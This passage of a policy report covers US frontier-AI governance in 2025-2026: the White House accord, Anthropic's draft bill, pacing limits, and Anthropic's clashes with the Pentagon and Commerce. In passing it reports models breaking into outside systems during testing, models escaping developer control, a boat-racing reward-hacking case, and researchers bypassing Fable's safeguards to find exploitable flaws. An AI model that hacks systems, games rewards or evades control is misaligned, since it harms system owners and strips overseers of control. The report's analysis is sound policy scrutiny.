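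That last condition could matter more than the launch delay, because labs use unreleased models themselves, including for research, and most earlier oversight proposals did not address this. But the framework has a large gap. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which include the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

People on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, complained that only technology companies could see the rulebook. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared a "de facto licensing regime" run in secret. Both objections are fair, since outsiders can't check whether officials treat rival labs alike.

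### The White House accord

On September 29, after several labs had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four steps for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

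1. Monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure models don't hack into systems.
2. Have an internal team check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this and receive reports from the other three groups.

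The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to, or had already promised to. The accord also leaves each company to choose its own auditor and decide what counts as a problem, so two companies could both comply while doing very different amounts of work.

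Zuckerberg was the accord's main author. Gold (2026) reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that the idea took shape at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’* that Zuckerberg circulated a draft and Huang gathered support for it.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House lunch where the leaders agreed to the accord, but Microsoft did not sign. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was also there, and Amazon did not sign either. The reason is unclear. Both companies sell cloud computing and other companies' models, so they may have seen the accord as a matter for the leading model developers. But both also train their own models, and Nvidia signed although it is mainly a chipmaker. The lack of a signature is not enough evidence to conclude that Microsoft opposed the accord.

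The signatories disagreed about the accord's purpose. Its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

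The main AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers and would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Trahan wants to put a civilian agency whose work the public can see and question in charge, rather than the national security agencies that run the voluntary reviews.

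Anthropic called for legislation in June, eight days after Trump's order on early access. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing and legal authority for the government to block dangerous models. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

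Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

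Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft requires outside evaluations and overrides state frontier laws but not child safety laws. Hashim identifies three main differences:

- **Evaluators.** The FRONTIER Act sets standards and licensing requirements for evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft they would register with Commerce and certify themselves. Labs could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.
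- **Blocking a model.** Anthropic's draft makes this much harder. The court would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public.
- **State powers.** Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

The draft's clearest weakness is its rule on evaluators, which bans fees that depend on the result but doesn't stop a lab from hiring an evaluator known to be lenient. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The 72-hour deadline for telling Commerce about an imminent risk would do little good if the evaluator hadn't looked hard enough to find one.

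The case for involving a court is better. A president with broad power to block models could use it against a company he disliked, and Anthropic had reason to worry about that after its disputes with the administration. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that, under the draft, the court would weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. He is right that this is lopsided. Federal judges deciding whether to grant a temporary order normally weigh the harm to both sides, and the draft could still protect labs from political pressure if it used that test.

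Hashim says the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. But under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and would change.

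On November 30, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That position is hard to reconcile with the draft. Amodei also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with AI law. A new draft bill would show whether Anthropic means to give up the override or only to narrow it.

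### Limits on speed and capability

In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists five principles for federal law: risk assessments; testing and auditing; evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access; a limit on how fast AI can improve itself; and measures to pace frontier development generally.

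The speed limit is a waiting period before a lab may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to set it at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, which would explain why Anthropic asks for a longer wait when the rule applies to every lab. This is also a reason to expect little from voluntary limits.

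The same day, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

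Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. If the *n* fragments that actually come next have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and usually falls steadily as developers train larger models on more data, so it could reveal a big jump in training.

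Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that limiting it would push labs towards reinforcement learning. This last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its models became far more capable.

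Perplexity is also a poor guide to human ability. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people did worse at this task than even small models of the time. OpenAI would need other tests to decide what perplexity corresponds to a given degree of superhuman skill. Perplexity might still help as one of several measures.

### Antitrust

An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could break antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. OpenAI's proposed limits raise this risk, and the meetings on standards under the September accord could too if the companies discussed when to release models. Gold reported that the labs have taken up antitrust law, and this risk may be why, though it is unclear what change they want.

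The labs' most likely aim is legal protection for cooperation on safety. Congress could write an antitrust exemption into a federal AI law. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, and the Defense Production Act gives them an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government oversees. A narrow exemption for sharing safety tests and incident reports would pose little risk to competition. An exemption that let the leading labs agree on release dates or capability limits would need government supervision, because the labs could use it to protect themselves from newer rivals.

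### What each lab wants now

Anthropic has the most detailed federal programme, although its draft bill and Amodei's latest essay conflict on state law. In 2025 OpenAI asked for relief from state rules. It has since proposed limits on its own models, but its November proposal calls for an agreement between labs rather than a statute. Both companies want the government or the industry to be able to slow development, which neither requested in its Action Plan submission.

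The clearest requests from Google, Meta and Microsoft still date from 2025. Google and Meta have since joined the voluntary measures, which place few burdens on them. xAI's position is the hardest to determine. Musk supported California's SB 1047 in 2024, but in December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish information about their training data.

| Lab | Should federal law override state law? | What it wants from federal policy | September accord |
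|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for frontier model security (2025) | Capability limits agreed between labs, with proof of safeguards before each increase | Signed |
| Anthropic | Yes for frontier laws in its October draft; mostly no in Amodei's November essay | Compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits; evaluators inside labs; a 60- to 90-day speed limit | Signed |
| Google | Yes, for frontier models (2025) | Voluntary federal testing, and no responsibility for customers' misuse (2025) | Signed |
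| Meta | Yes (2025) | Company-run controls with outside audits; support for open models (2025) | Signed, and Zuckerberg drafted it |
| Microsoft | Its lobbyists reportedly backed the moratorium (2025) | Proper funding for NIST (2025) | Attended but did not sign |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear beyond the accord | Signed |

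## Why did Trump officials attack Anthropic, and how did other labs fare?

The Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic became public in October 2025, two weeks after California's governor signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. The immediate cause was an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who ran its policy team at the time.

### The exchange of October 2025

Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, compared people looking at AI to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark wrote that people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature". As evidence, Clark said that Anthropic's latest model showed more signs of awareness that it was a tool, and that AI systems had begun writing parts of their successors' code.

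Clark's brief policy advice was that labs should listen to the public, and that the public should force labs to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He named no bill and did not mention state law. His remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" comes closest to supporting the later accusation, but he expected a crisis and was arguing for disclosure rules before it came.

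David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI and crypto "czar", answered on X on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups. Clark found the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, a prominent Democratic donor, defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks then accused Anthropic of trying to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states.

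Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week after Sacks's first post. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), he praised Vice President Vance and listed Anthropic's work for the government. He said that Anthropic preferred a federal standard but had backed SB 53 because Congress was too slow. He also cited a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that found Claude less politically biased than most major rivals.

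Sacks gave up the czar post in March 2026. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside advisory group whose members include Mark Zuckerberg and Google co-founder Sergey Brin.

### State laws, chips and hiring

Anthropic had already opposed the administration on two issues Sacks cared about. It had fought the moratorium on state AI laws. It also wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Sacks defended selling Nvidia's weaker chips there. Amodei wrote in his reply that filling Chinese data centres with American chips was a bigger threat to US leadership than a state law covering only the largest companies.

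Anthropic's hiring made the chip dispute more partisan. It had recruited several former Biden administration officials, including Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, and Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the AI Safety Institute. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, became Anthropic's head of national security and gave the Senate a statement on competition with China in December 2025 (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Buchanan and Chhabra had both worked on the chip controls that Trump was loosening. Amodei replied that every major lab hired from both parties, and that Anthropic's advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term.

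Amodei met administration officials in Washington two days after Chhabra's appearance. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described this as an attempt to mend relations. But in January, Amodei said that allowing advanced Nvidia chips into China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson later raised the remark with Clark in an interview.

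### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

Internal documents showing that Anthropic chose a policy to hurt competitors would be good evidence for Sacks's charge, but none have become public. Without them, the charge can be judged by whether the rules Anthropic supports cost its rivals much more than they cost Anthropic, and whether Anthropic drops its principles when keeping them would lose it a lot of money.

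SB 53 gives the charge some support. The law requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, and Anthropic had published its own since 2023, so complying cost it little. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had published similar documents. Writing and publishing a protocol would take a larger share of revenue at a company just above the law's threshold of $500 million a year than at Anthropic, which was bringing in money at a rate of $7 billion a year, but that share would still be tiny.

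Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that threshold to protect start-ups. He slightly overstated the exemption, because developers below the threshold must still publish basic information and report serious incidents if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Very few start-ups can afford that much computing, so the law is weak evidence that Anthropic was damaging them.

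Sacks's claim about a state "frenzy" is even weaker. Six months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, state legislators had already introduced the hundreds of bills that OpenAI counted. In 2024, Anthropic had asked California to narrow the stricter SB 1047.

Chip controls are harder to judge, because they would slow Chinese labs that compete with Anthropic. But Amodei said that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and that no other frontier lab had done so. His North Korea remark came two months after Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A company that cared only about its commercial interests would probably have been more tactful.

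"Fear-mongering" suggests that Anthropic exaggerates dangers to get its way. Clark and Amodei wrote about such dangers at OpenAI in December 2016, years before they founded Anthropic. Their example was an AI that learned to drive in circles in a boat-racing game, hitting the same targets and repeatedly catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Their concern therefore looks sincere, though that doesn't rule out their favouring rules that suit them.

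The evidence so far does not support Sacks's charge. A milder but fair criticism is that Anthropic tends to ask for laws that require roughly what it already does. Its leaked draft bill, with lenient rules for evaluators, is a better example of this than SB 53, although lenient rules would also burden its rivals less.

### The Pentagon dispute

The next clash was over a two-year contract, worth up to $200 million, that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic in July 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had already given Anthropic top secret clearance after an 18-month review. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute.

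In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons autonomously.

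The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military action. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception. If his account is right, the military had good reason to object, since a commander in combat can't wait for a company's approval. But the Pentagon could have avoided this problem by buying from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

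On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause or be declared a supply chain risk. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

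Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* tracks the Washington case, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) compares the early rulings.

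| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's ban, Hegseth's contractor boycott and a designation under a defence procurement law | A designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the measures | April 8: left the designation in force |
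| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

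The D.C. Circuit majority deferred to Hegseth. It held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its own and its contractors' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

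The two rulings can partly coexist. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of military systems under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling covers the wider boycott and the bans at other agencies. But the courts disagree about whether the government violated the Constitution. Judges have good reason to defer to the military about what software it runs, but that reasoning doesn't extend to stopping a contractor from using Claude for unrelated work. It is also hard to believe that Hegseth and Michael feared sabotage, since Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic as essential and Michael kept bargaining.

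Both cases may continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has since 2018 reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

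### The June export controls

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was using it.

On June 9 Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and released Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

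The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could spot the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). If that is right, an even-handed rule would have restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.5 too.

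The administration objected partly to Anthropic's conduct. A senior official blamed its "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said the experience had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Amodei had refused requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The official was anonymous, and most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, so outsiders can't easily tell how serious the flaw was.

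In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic repeated what it had said two days earlier, that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic said the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

On June 26 Commerce let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, computing power for testing and dedicated research teams. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to end the dispute.

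Amodei signed the White House accord on September 29, four days after Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic continued the lawsuit, asking the full court two weeks later to rehear the case.

### OpenAI's backstop and the other labs

OpenAI also drew criticism in late 2025, over federal support for AI infrastructure. In an October 27 letter to OSTP, it asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and electrical grid equipment, and suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers. On November 5, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips. Critics took this to mean that taxpayers would cover OpenAI's debts if its spending didn't pay off.

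Friar withdrew the word within hours. Sacks wrote the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because other companies would replace any frontier lab that failed, and that he doubted anyone was really asking for one. He refused Friar politely, though he had accused Anthropic of manipulation three weeks earlier. Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. This was consistent with the October letter, which sought guarantees for manufacturers, but the tax credit would still have been a large subsidy for OpenAI's own projects.

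OpenAI also did better at the Pentagon. Hours after Hegseth cut off Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work. It let the Pentagon use them for "all lawful purposes" but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. Amodei told staff that the promised protections were "safety theater". Altman later admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI and the Pentagon added clearer wording on surveillance.

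The two companies' limits sounded alike, but OpenAI's relied heavily on existing law, while Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even where the law allowed more. That difference could explain why the Pentagon chose OpenAI, but it doesn't explain the boycott of Anthropic. Altman opposed Anthropic's designation, and the Clearinghouse lists court briefs supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees and from four technology trade groups. Microsoft also backed Anthropic in the California case.

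xAI did well even when Musk and Trump were fighting. Musk left the government in May 2025, and in June, after he attacked the tax bill, Trump threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. Yet in July the Pentagon gave xAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Musk and Trump had made up by the end of the year, and in February 2026 xAI accepted the "all lawful" terms for classified systems. The government also depends on SpaceX's rockets, which makes Musk costly to punish.

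### Was Anthropic singled out?

Anthropic received a supply chain designation and an order that took a released model offline. None of the other five labs received either. In June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW, but that was a request made before wide release, while the order to Anthropic was binding and took effect immediately.

The Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, is investigating OpenAI as well as Anthropic. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony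 from Anthropic executives later that month, but said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The labs' disclosures about models breaking into outside systems gave the agency an ordinary reason to investigate.

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its terms and, on Lin's reading of the evidence, for arguing about them in public. The June order followed a specific security report, but Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable voluntarily and mutual distrust probably made it harsher. The government took no formal measure against Anthropic over the state laws that Sacks complained about.

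Amodei told staff that officials were targeting Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. OpenAI's president had donated to Trump's super PAC, and OpenAI got gentler treatment. But so did Microsoft and Google, and this report has no record of a comparable gift from their leaders. The contract dispute explains more of the difference than donations do.
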